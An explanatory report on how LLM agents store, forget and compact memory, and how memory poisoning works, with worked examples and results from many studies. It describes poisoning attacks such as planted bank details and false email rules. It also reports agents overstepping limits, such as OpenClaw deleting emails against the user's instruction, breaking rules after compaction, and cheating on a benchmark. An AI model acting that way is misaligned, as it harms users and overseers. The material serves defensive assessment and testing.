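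*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) finds that agents that learn from past tasks tend to follow the examples they retrieve, so a stored mistake spreads to later tasks. In one experiment, the researchers added errors to the initial memory of AgentDriver, a driving agent. Its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs, even though it added nothing further to its memory.

When an agent turns its records into general rules, an error can outlast the record that caused it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which an agent derives a faulty rule, acts on it, and derives the rule again from the result. Their alternative saves only what the agent did and how it turned out, and works out new guidance for each task. Among the designs they compared, it had the highest overall success rate on unseen tasks and used the fewest model calls on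 average, but it requires the system to keep the raw records.

Drift can affect safety even when every saved experience is harmless. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in household and web environments after every 20 learning steps. The agents stored experience only from benign tasks, yet attacks on them succeeded more often as that experience accumulated. Attack success rates rose early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. A safety test of an agent with an empty memory could therefore overstate how safe the same agent will be months later.

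### Facts to document

The table lists what a memory description should record about the write and read paths, with the answers for Nadia's assistant.

| Fact | Nadia's assistant |
|---|---|
| What triggers a write, and whether the user learns of it | a job after every session; no notice |
| Selection rule, including the prompt and the model | "Extract lasting facts about the user"; prompt and model version attached |
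| Whose statements count as sources | only the user's messages |
| How entries merge, and what happens to exceptions | similar entries become one sentence; exceptions disappear |
| How the software handles contradictions, and in what order | it removes duplicates first, then replaces old entries |
| Provenance fields, and which of them survive merging | the date of the latest write |
| Verification before use, with error rates in both directions | none |
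| What always loads, and up to what limit | nothing |
| How the software forms a query and searches | the user's message, unchanged; embeddings only |
| Ranking signals and weights | recency, importance and relevance, each with weight 1 |
| Amount returned | two entries |
| Position in the prompt and the text around the entries | before the user's message, under the heading "Known facts" |
| What prevails in a conflict | no rule |
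| Tests with a store that has been in use | none; the developer tested with an empty store |

An assessor could predict both of Nadia's problems from this table. The extraction prompt and the missing provenance explain the first-class seats, and the limit of two entries with equal weights explains the missing wheelchair space. Each answer in the table needs a date and a version number.

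## How agents forget: eviction, decay and compression

If Nadia's train-booking assistant saves a few entries after every session, its store will eventually hold thousands, which adds noise to every search. Its context window fills up much sooner. Developers therefore give agents ways to forget, but any of these methods can also remove something the agent still needs.

### Four processes called forgetting

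Suppose Ines runs a guesthouse, and an agent answers her guests' messages. Its memory contains the entry "Breakfast starts at 7:30", but breakfast starts at 8:00. A developer might say that the agent "forgets" this entry in any of four cases.

| Process | What happens | Can "7:30" still reach a guest? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | the software deletes the entry from the store | Only from derived copies, such as a summary |
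| Lower ranking | the entry's weight falls with time, so searches list it further down | Yes, when no other entry matches the question better |
| Replacement | "Breakfast starts at 8:00" overwrites the entry or marks it as out of date | Only if the software keeps old versions and a search returns one |
| Loss in a summary | the software shortens a long conversation, and the summary leaves the time out | Yes, if a saved entry or transcript still contains it |

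A privacy officer can't tell from the word "forgetting" whether any data has been deleted. Ranking a memory lower deletes nothing, so it can't satisfy a user's request for deletion. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sorts forgetting by what triggers it, such as the passage of time, a user's request or the detection of dangerous content. A description of how an agent forgets needs to include both the trigger and the effect on the stored text.

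### Which entry goes

Eviction means removing items according to a rule when a store or the context window is full. Suppose the guesthouse agent's store has room for five entries, and the agent needs to save a sixth on day 100.

| Entry | Written | Last retrieved | Importance, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never restart the boiler remotely: it leaked gas in January" | day 5 | day 60 | 9 |
| "Breakfast starts at 7:30" (false) | day 20 | day 99 | 4 |
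| "Mr Weber is deaf and needs the flashing fire alarm" | day 30 | day 35 | 8 |
| "The taxi firm on the card has closed" | day 55 | day 70 | 5 |
| "A guest liked the plum jam" | day 90 | day 90 | 1 |

A first-in, first-out rule removes the entry written earliest. Luo and colleagues describe this as the typical rule for records stored in chronological order. A least-recently-used rule, which is standard in computing, removes the entry that has gone longest without being retrieved. Importance-based eviction removes the entry with the lowest importance rating.

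An expiry time removes entries at a fixed age, whether or not the store is full. The age can be measured from the day an entry was written or from when it was last retrieved. Du describes such fixed rules as predictable and easy to debug, but says they don't account for context.

| Rule | What goes on day 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | the boiler warning | the agent may restart a boiler that has leaked gas |
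| Least recently used | Mr Weber's alarm | he returns in autumn to an alarm he can't hear |
| Lowest importance | the plum jam | no harm |
| Expiry 60 days after writing | the boiler warning, the breakfast time and Mr Weber's alarm | the mistake goes, and so do two safety facts |
| Expiry 60 days after last retrieval | Mr Weber's alarm | the mistake stays |

Importance-based eviction does best here, but only because the ratings are sensible. If the model had given the entry about Mr Weber's alarm a rating of 1 when it wrote it, eviction could have removed that entry instead of the entry about the jam.

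Only expiry counted from when an entry was written removes the false breakfast time, and it does so by luck, because none of these rules checks whether an entry is true. Ines could exempt the boiler warning and Mr Weber's alarm from all the rules, but the store holds only five entries, so this would leave three places for everything else.

### Decay formulas and what they delete

Decay is a gradual fall in an entry's weight with time or disuse. In the simplest version, the software multiplies the weight by a fixed factor every hour. With a factor of 0.995, the weight after t hours is

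weight(t) = 0.995^t

The recency score halves after ln(0.5) / ln(0.995) ≈ 138 hours, or just under six days. After 30 days it is 2.7% of its original value, and after a year it is practically zero. The text stays in the store unless the developer adds a threshold for deletion, so a search that finds nothing better can still return it.

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, use a formula from psychology, based on Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on how quickly people forget what they have learned:

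R = exp(−t/S)

R is the retention of an entry, t is the time since it was last recalled (or since it was written), and S is its strength, which starts at 1. Each time the agent recalls the entry, the software adds 1 to S and resets t to 0. According to Zhong and colleagues, recall makes forgetting less probable. They designed the model for AI companions because they thought a companion would seem more natural if it forgot minor things, and they call the model exploratory and highly simplified.

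Suppose a developer adds a threshold q and deletes any entry whose R falls below it. Solving exp(−t/S) < q for t gives

t > S × ln(1/q)

With q = 0.1 and t in days, the entry goes after about 2.3 × S days without a retrieval.

| Retrievals so far | S | Days without retrieval before deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 11.5 |
| 29 | 30 | 69.1 |
| 99 | 100 | 230.3 |

Guests ask about breakfast every day, so the false entry's t never gets much above one day, while the time it can last without a retrieval grows by 2.3 days with every question. As long as guests keep asking, the entry never expires. The boiler warning, written on day 5, would be gone by day 8 unless someone asked about the boiler before then.

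Corrections are also at a disadvantage. On day 100 Ines tells the agent that breakfast starts at 8:00, and the software saves this as a new entry with S = 1. By then the old entry has an S of about 80 and could last half a year without being retrieved. If the read path returns only one entry per question and picks the old one, the correction disappears in less than three days. If it returns both, the decay of both entries restarts each morning and the agent has to choose between two breakfast times. Overwriting the old entry avoids the problem, provided the software detects that the two conflict.

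### When the clock starts

An expiry time counted from last use has the same weakness as MemoryBank's formula, because retrieval shows only that an entry matched a question. If the time is counted from the day the entry was written, retrieval can't extend it, but the agent still can by saving its own answers. If the agent wrongly tells a guest that breakfast is at 7:30 and the write path stores that message as a fact, the mistake gets a new date. To prevent this, the software must give the new entry the date of its original source, which requires provenance.

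Counting an entry's age from its last use makes sense for a habit that the user would correct if it were wrong, such as a preferred greeting. Counting from when the entry was written is safer for facts that change without notice, such as prices and opening hours. For a safety rule, it is better to count from when a person last confirmed the entry, and to have the software ask for confirmation when the time runs out instead of deleting the rule.

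Some systems mix clocks. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, store memories as a graph and give each item a score:

score = 0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × centrality + 0.20 × newness

An item's recency halves every 90 days after its last access, and its newness halves every 1,000 conversation turns after its creation. Its frequency rises with the number of accesses, and its centrality rises with the number of links to other items. Every 400 turns, the software deletes items that score below 0.10.

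With these numbers, newness alone keeps every item above the threshold for its first 1,000 turns, and recency alone keeps it there for 90 × log₂(3.5) ≈ 163 days after its last access. The rule will therefore never remove a false item that the agent retrieves every five months.

Software can also count an "access" without a useful retrieval. Rusu and colleagues' software finds the items closest to a question, follows their links to collect up to 15 items, and counts an access for all of them. It also counts an access to an existing item when a new statement duplicates it. In a graph of Ines's guesthouse, a question about parking could reset the clock for the breakfast time because both items link to the building.

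### How compaction loses an instruction

Agent software typically triggers compaction when the context window is 90% to 95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The software prompts a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far. It then starts a new context containing the summary and an instruction to continue.

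Summaries usually include the goal and the progress, because an agent needs to know what remains to be done, but they can omit rules about what it must not do, since it can continue without them. Repeated summaries make this worse. Du calls the gradual loss of rare details "summarization drift". In Du's example, the first-day instruction "never call the production database directly" may survive one summary but tends to vanish by the third.

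In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw trashed and archived hundreds of a user's emails without her approval, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The user, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had asked it to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent continued after she told it to stop, and she had to end its processes on her computer. Yue said the same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction.

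The reports rely on Yue's posts and screenshots, and she was not sure of the full explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and might have missed one. When she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her rule, it answered that it did and had violated it. Her question had just repeated the rule, so the answer is weak evidence that the rule had survived compaction.

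The agent then wrote the rule into a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that text in this file effectively survives compaction, whereas Yue's original instruction was only in the chat. Compaction doesn't change a file on disk, but the rule can affect the agent only if the software loads it back into the context window afterwards, as Claude Code does with the main CLAUDE.md file.

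### Experiments on lost rules

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated Yue's situation 100 times with an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted message then prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions.

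The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%). When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, unauthorised deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. One possible reason the agent still broke a rule it had just received is that a summary can also change the task. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary changed the task from "suggest deletions" to deleting promotional emails and spam.

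Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran a broader test with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. With the rule in the context window, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. In an analysis of five of the models, they broke the rule in 38% of runs where the summary had omitted it and in none where the summary had kept it. (Some of those runs also contained text meant to get the rule omitted from the summary.) Models that never received a rule did what it would have forbidden 47% of the time, because that was usually what the user had asked for.

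Chen also had one model write the summary and another continue the task. In tests of five company rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs after reading its own summaries and in 53% after reading DeepSeek's. A safety test of the model that acts can therefore miss a fault in the model that summarises, and some products use a separate, cheaper model for summaries.

The damage depended heavily on the kind of rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as revealing a social security number. So a test based on obviously dangerous requests would find little wrong. The rules most at risk are those an organisation has invented for itself, because the model has no other source for them.

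Chen asked for very short summaries, which raises the violation rate. With a limit of 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and the models broke rules in 7% of runs. With a limit of 15 words, 23% survived and violations rose to 28% of runs.

Salle and colleagues used stronger models and much longer tasks. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch. Three rules forbid it from copying the original, using the internet, or submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary drew on the one before, so a lost rule could not be recovered. Averaged over all summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Newer models may write better summaries, but the researchers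 couldn't separate this from other differences between the models.

Task scores barely reflected the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted their context after 160,000 tokens or after 380,000, although the lower threshold meant 15 or more compactions per run for GPT-5.4. The agents could reread their code from disk to see what they had built, but the rules were not saved there. The loss of rules can't explain when agents began to cheat in these runs, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

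The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions and found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

These results look much better than those of Wang and colleagues, whose summaries kept only 17% of the rules on average. But they inserted the rules into long histories that were often unrelated to the rules, and most of their summarising models were small. Instructions about how to work fared worst in their tests too. The 81% is probably the better guide for a current coding agent, and the 17% for a small model summarising a long, varied conversation.

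### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most reliable remedy in these experiments, which Chen calls pinning, is to store rules separately and add them word for word after each summary. Pinning brought violations back to 0% for all seven models and took about 47 tokens. It also didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was part of an uncompacted conversation.

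Pinning requires a person or program to identify the rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any rules into a list, which kept 90% to 95% of them. They then had another model choose between two actions, only one of which obeyed the rule. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, which is little better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. The small model read only users' messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened during the task.

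A list of rules needs its own way to remove entries that no longer apply. For example, the rule "Don't act until I tell you to" stops applying once the user approves. The agent may keep asking for permission it already has if the rule stays on the list, or treat one approval as covering everything that follows if the software removes the rule too early.

The effect of compaction also depends on where a rule comes from. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, because the software preserved that message. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule came from the user, by 45 when it was a memory entry in the conversation and by 33 when it came from a tool. Developers therefore can't rely on a rule just because it is still in the memory store, since the agent will act without it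 unless the read path selects it again.

Salle and colleagues tried saving the whole history in a file and putting the file's location in the summary. In principle, the agent can then recover any rule the summary left out, but this didn't improve task scores. An agent also has no reason to look for a rule that its summary doesn't mention.

Users can make an agent more likely to retain a rule by stating it explicitly, marking it as important and repeating it late in the conversation. All three helped in Wang and colleagues' tests, but none made retention reliable.

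An assessor can test whether a rule survives compaction by using a harmless one, such as not opening a particular folder. They should give the rule once, at the start, and then set a task that requires a file from that folder only after several compactions. Yue's experience suggests using as much data as the agent will handle in practice, since her small test inbox never triggered the fault.

### Comparing policies for what to keep

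*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* compares four policies for adding entries to the memory of three agents that learn from past tasks. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one classifies network attacks. The "fixed" policy keeps the agent's initial examples and adds nothing. "Add all" saves every finished task, "coarse" lets a language model decide what to save, and "strict" saves only results that match the correct answer.

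| Policy | Hospital records: accuracy | Entries | Driving: success | Entries | Network attacks: accuracy | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.9% | 100 | 40.5% | 180 | 60.3% | 100 |
| Add all | 13.0% | 2,411 | 32.5% | 2,125 | 60.0% | 1,300 |
| Coarse | 31.4% | 1,881 | 37.0% | 1,161 | 60.7% | 1,083 |
| Strict | 38.9% | 1,012 | 50.9% | 1,178 | 63.3% | 860 |

Saving everything was the worst policy for all three agents, though only barely for the network agent. Performance depended on whether the stored examples were correct, and a smaller store was not better in itself. On hospital records, the agent with 100 entries did far worse than the one with 1,881. On driving, the coarse and strict policies produced stores of almost the same size, but their success rates differed by 14 points.

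The strict policy is hard to reproduce outside an experiment because it uses the correct answers, which a deployed agent rarely has. It stands in for a person who checks every result. Most developers could realistically use the coarse policy, but for driving it did worse than adding nothing to memory.

The study also tested a combined deletion policy, which removes entries that the agent has rarely retrieved recently and entries that led to poor results when the agent used them as examples. Together, selective addition and deletion improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over unrestricted memory growth. Judging entries by their results is better than judging them by age or use because it can catch a false entry that the agent retrieves every day. However, it works only where the software receives feedback on how a task went, and guests who arrive half an hour early for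 breakfast, for example, may never report it to the agent.

Rusu and colleagues tested their scoring rule on a graph of 27,021 items, built from the conversations behind 500 test questions. One round of deletion removed 9.8% of the items and 9.5% of the stored data. Word overlap with the correct answers barely changed (0.292 before, 0.293 after). The share of answers that a model judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the change from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6. The deletion probably did little harm, but it also saved little space. Only three in ten answers were judged correct before the deletion, so accuracy could fall further in a system with a better memory.

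Chen compared the safety of different ways to trim the context window. Agents broke the rule in 38% of runs when the software kept only the most recent messages (first in, first out), in 26% when a language model wrote a summary, and in none when the software kept both the oldest and the newest messages. Rules tend to come at the start of a conversation, so removing the oldest text first is a particularly bad choice. Keeping the oldest message worked because Chen had put the rule there, and it wouldn't protect a rule that the user adds halfway through.

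### Protection and lost warnings

Gu and colleagues, who work at the telephone company China Mobile, argue that forgetting makes agents safer because malicious text, passwords and personal details can do no harm once they are deleted. They tested their system on records from the company's customer service assistant and claim "100% elimination of security risks" while keeping more than 70% of high-value content. These are the developer's own figures, and they mean the system may have lost nearly 30% of that content. Such a filter can also remove only what it recognises as dangerous, so it could miss an entry that looks harmless, such as "Breakfast starts at 7:30".

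The general argument is sound for personal data that the agent no longer needs, because deleting it reduces what can leak, whether or not it is true. The argument is much weaker for errors. Age and frequency of use don't distinguish false entries from true ones, and a mistake that is used often can outlast everything else in the store. An expiry time counted from when an entry is written does limit how long a mistake can last, but the same limit applies to the boiler warning.

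Warnings and corrections are especially vulnerable because they are often old, rarely retrieved and written only once. As long as the boiler works, nobody asks about it, and the warning's score falls with each month it goes unretrieved. The average results in these experiments can hide such losses. In a test with 500 questions, forgetting a fire alarm would count as one wrong answer, the same as forgetting a jam.

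It makes sense to forget personal details and trivia by default, and to exempt safety rules, warnings and corrections from decay and eviction. A correction should last at least as long as every copy of the error it corrects, or the error can come back. But a false entry on the exempt list won't expire on its own, so someone has to review the list, and the description of the agent's memory should name that person.

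### Facts to document

The table contrasts statements that would be too vague for an assessor with usable ones for a larger version of the guesthouse agent.

| Fact | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Process | "Old memories fade" | "The software deletes the entry and its embedding" |
| Rule and trigger | "Removes less relevant memories" | "At 500 entries, deletes the one with the lowest importance; every night, deletes expired entries" |
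| Parameters | "Gradual decay" | "Ranking weight × 0.995 per hour; no deletion by weight; expiry after 60 days" |
| Clock | "After 60 days" | "60 days from the date of the original source; retrieval and rewriting don't restart it" |
| Exemptions | "Keeps important information" | "Entries that Ines marks as safety rules or corrections; she reviews them every three months" |
| Compaction | "Handles long conversations automatically" | "At 90% of the window; summary model and prompt attached; the system message and the rule list return word for word" |
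| Log | "Fully auditable" | "Entry number, rule and time of each removal; a copy of each summary" |
| Reversal | "Recoverable" | "Ines can restore an evicted entry for 30 days" |

If Mr Weber gets a room without a flashing alarm, Ines can check the log to see which rule removed the entry about the alarm, and change that rule. She can restore entries for up to 30 days after eviction, so when a guest asks for data to be deleted, those copies must be deleted too.

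## How false or hostile memories affect later actions

Suppose Marta runs a joinery workshop and uses an agent to read her email and pay her suppliers. She asks it to summarise her inbox, which includes a message, supposedly from her timber supplier, with new bank account details. The agent summarises the message accurately, and Marta deletes it. But the agent has also saved the new account number as a fact about the supplier. When she asks it to pay the timber invoice three weeks later, it sends the money to that account, which belongs to a stranger.

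Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that affects its later behaviour. It often starts as a prompt injection. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that a prompt injection must be present in the context window each time it is to work, whereas poisoning needs only one successful write. Without persistent memory, Marta's agent could have misdirected a payment only in the session in which it read the hostile text. A claim that arrived in a stranger's email also looks more trustworthy when the agent later retrieves it as one of its own notes.

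### Four steps between the email and the payment

For the false account number to do harm, the agent must write it to memory, the entry must survive until Marta pays an invoice, the read path must select it, and the agent must act on it. The probability of harm is the product of four conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(survives | written) × P(retrieved | survives) × P(acted on | retrieved)

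The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Step | Probability | Design choice that governs it | Marta's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.8 | what triggers a write, and which sources count | saves facts from any email |
| Survives | 0.9 | merging, correction, expiry and eviction | keeps supplier details indefinitely |
| Retrieved | 0.5 | whether entries always load, how the search ranks them, how many it returns | returns the three closest entries |
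| Acted on | 0.6 | the agent's permissions, the text around entries, and approval of actions | pays without asking |

The product is 0.216, so the first timber payment goes astray about 22% of the time. Halving any one probability halves the result.

A stored entry can also affect several later tasks. If Marta pays the supplier ten times, and each payment independently has a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of going wrong while the entry survives, the probability of at least one bad payment is 0.8 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 0.70. The real figure would be lower, because an agent that ignores an entry once will probably ignore it again in a similar task. Still, a rate measured on one later task can greatly understate the risk over a year.

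### What agents save from outside content

Dash and colleagues tested the first step, getting hostile content into persistent memory, on two open-source agents. The agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both ran on the model gpt-oss-120b. The attacker could plant text in web pages, emails, files or tool output, but could not see or edit the memory. The 3,240 test cases covered six types of attack. On average across the types, OpenClaw stored the hostile content in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%.

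OpenClaw and HERMES differed most on false facts written to look like ordinary company policy, with no instruction to remember anything. OpenClaw stored 8% of these and HERMES 65%. Dash and colleagues attribute this to HERMES's looser instructions about what to save. HERMES also consolidates its memory after only 2,200 characters, which gives an attacker more opportunities. The results come from a single model. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers pasted the hostile text beside the user's request and labelled it as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it.

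*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models. The attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant, and tries to make the assistant store an invented fact about the user. The same attack wording had to work for many documents and false facts. The table covers false memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as how it handles files.

| Model | Stored when the model manages memory | Stored when a separate program manages it | Retrieved for a related task | Acted on once retrieved |
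|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much safer than the other models, almost entirely because it rarely stored false memories. When the researchers put a false memory in its store themselves, it acted on that memory in 60% of related tasks. It rejected invented preferences and beliefs less often, storing 64% of them.

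These storage rates depend on both the model and how the product presents documents and memory tools to it. GPT-5.5 stored nearly all the attacks when the researchers copied ChatGPT's setup, and fewer when they copied Claude's or Gemini's. An assessor therefore can't assume that GPT-5.5's 91.5% storage rate applies to another product that runs the same model.

An attacker can deliver the false content by email alone. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent disguised messages to five kinds of agent with long-term memory, running on four models. The agents stored the hostile content about 98% of the time, and it influenced a later task about 60% of the time. According to Torres and colleagues, such agents tend to retain every interaction, so an attacker hardly has to persuade them to save anything.

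### Whether the entry lasts and comes back

Pulipaka and colleagues found that whether a false memory was retrieved depended mostly on whether the task was related to it. A separate model chose which memories were relevant, and it selected the false one for 94% to 98% of related agent tasks but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. The researchers added the false memories directly to a store of harmless ones and tested them in a new session, so their figures don't account for the second step, in which weeks of merging and eviction might remove or change an entry.

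MemoryDojo includes that step, because the memory keeps changing as the agent works through a series of tasks. The attacker acts only once, planting an instruction in the first task. The table gives Yang and colleagues' results for GPT-5.6-Luna. The last column gives results for the same test with attack wording that another model had refined for each memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Acted on in later tasks | Acted on at least once in a series | Acted on in later tasks, refined attack |
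|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 29.8% |

Graphiti and Mem0 had almost the same rate of harmful actions, for different reasons. Graphiti stored the instruction nearly every time, but its search returns short statements about how things are related, and these often omitted the instruction. Mem0 extracts facts from each session before saving them, and this step dropped the instruction in about four cases out of ten. Changing Graphiti to return whole episodes might improve its answers but remove most of this accidental protection.

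Refining the attack's wording tripled its success rate against Letta. Retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of retrievals that the agent acted on rose from 24% to 64%. A low success rate for one fixed attack is therefore weak evidence that an agent is resistant.

The poisoned entries also multiplied, because the agent's record of following the instruction can become a new copy of it. In the refined attack on A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved a poisoned entry retrieved at least one of these copies, sometimes together with the original. If Marta deleted the entry with the false account number, a second entry might remain that says "Paid the timber supplier at the new account".

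How long the effect lasted depended on the read path. In series of up to 60 tasks drawn from four kinds of work, harmful actions became less frequent over time with four of the memory systems. With Letta, they stayed at about 15% of tasks, even when more than 30 sessions had passed since the attack. Letta supplies a core memory to every session, so a planted instruction stored there reaches the agent as reliably as a safety rule would.

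### Poisoning a memory that is already full

Many experiments start with an empty store, where a planted entry has no other entries to compete with. The best-known example is the test of MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues published in 2025. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory is shared among many people, and only needs to be able to ask it questions. Dong and colleagues reported that they succeeded in planting an entry in over 95% of attempts and that, on most of their datasets, over 70% of attacks changed a later answer.

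Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attack was meant to make the agent return one patient's data when staff asked about another. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the memory already held six harmless entries, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 7% and 0%.

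The agent in that test retrieved three entries per question. When the researchers raised the number to ten and let the attacker send four messages instead of two, the attack's success rate rose again, to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. A developer who retrieves more entries to avoid missing a useful one also makes retrieving a planted one more likely.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to poison this way. Their evidence is thin because they used one pair of patients, one target question and 50 wordings of the attack, on small models that were already old. Their agent also ranked entries by how many characters differed from the question, whereas most current systems compare meanings. A large store protects against a planted entry only if other entries match the question better. In Marta's store, thousands of notes about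 doors and deliveries would not rank above a planted note about the timber supplier's bank account when the question is about that account.

MemoryDojo gives a better test of the same idea. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the tasks began. The agent then acted on the planted instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, the rate with Memora. It never did so with Letta, whose retrieval of the planted instruction fell from 56% to 8%. But in the same Memora runs, the agent followed the instruction at least once in 45% of the series. The per-series rate is more informative when a single wrong action could do serious harm, as with a bank transfer, while the per-task rate is enough for something minor like a lunch reminder.

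### From a stored entry to an action

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) measured separately whether an agent stores a false memory and whether it acts on it. The attacker can place documents in a collection that the agent searches. In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up compliance rules and save them, and the agent finds a false rule about copying emails to an outside address. Two harmless sessions follow, and in the fourth the user asks for a project email. The attack succeeds if the agent sends an email to the attacker's address.

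This set-up makes it very easy to get hostile content into the agent's memory. The collection held only three documents, two of them hostile, and the user had asked the agent to save what it found. The email tool was simulated. Leong therefore makes no claim about how often such attacks would work on a deployed product, and uses the experiment to compare where different models and defences stop the attack.

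In October 2026, Leong ran the test on 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven sent the email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and eleven more did so in some runs. GPT-5.4 had the false rule in its memory in all 40 runs but never emailed the attacker, so it appeared to remember the rule and decline to follow it.

But the user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no project news. GPT-5.4 had not sent any email. In a follow-up, the user gave the agent three updates and asked it to send the message.

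| Model | Emailed the attacker when asked for a draft | Emailed the attacker when asked to send |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 runs | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

Leong designed the follow-up after seeing the first results and changed the supply of content and the permission to send at the same time. The follow-up therefore can't show which change mattered, but it does show that the zeros in the first column were due to the task.

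Two other results of zero were equally misleading. In an early screen of 21 models, the document collection was empty, so the agents had nothing hostile to find, and none of 210 runs ended in an email to the attacker. Later, a bug in the memory tool discarded the text of each saved rule. GPT-5.1 emailed the attacker in none of the ten runs with the bug and in all ten runs without it. Anyone who tests an agent for poisoning should first confirm that the planted entry is in the store and that the agent can retrieve it.

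The wording of the stored entry seems to matter too. In the follow-up, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 emailed the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs in which they had stored the rule as a plain directive. They never did so in the other 23 runs, where they had stored a warning, a version with a request for verification, or no mention of the address. This is a correlation in a small sample, and a model that writes a cautious note may already be more cautious in that run. An effect of wording is still plausible, because only the entry carries over to the later session.

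How memory reaches the model also affects the last two steps. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw, on the same model. Of the hostile entries each agent had stored, 65% influenced a later session on HERMES and 17% did on OpenClaw. HERMES copies its memory into the standing instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model starts a search. Multiplying the storage rate by the rate of later influence for each type of attack, then averaging across types, gives about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

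Multiplying rates this way is valid only if each rate is measured on the cases that passed the previous step. In the six-model comparison by Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.4's three rates for agent actions multiply to 79%, which is higher than any end-to-end rate they report for such actions. They measured each step separately, using false memories that the model might never have stored itself. End to end, the attack changed the agent's actions in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in 0% to 5% of unrelated ones.

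### Poisoning outside the laboratory

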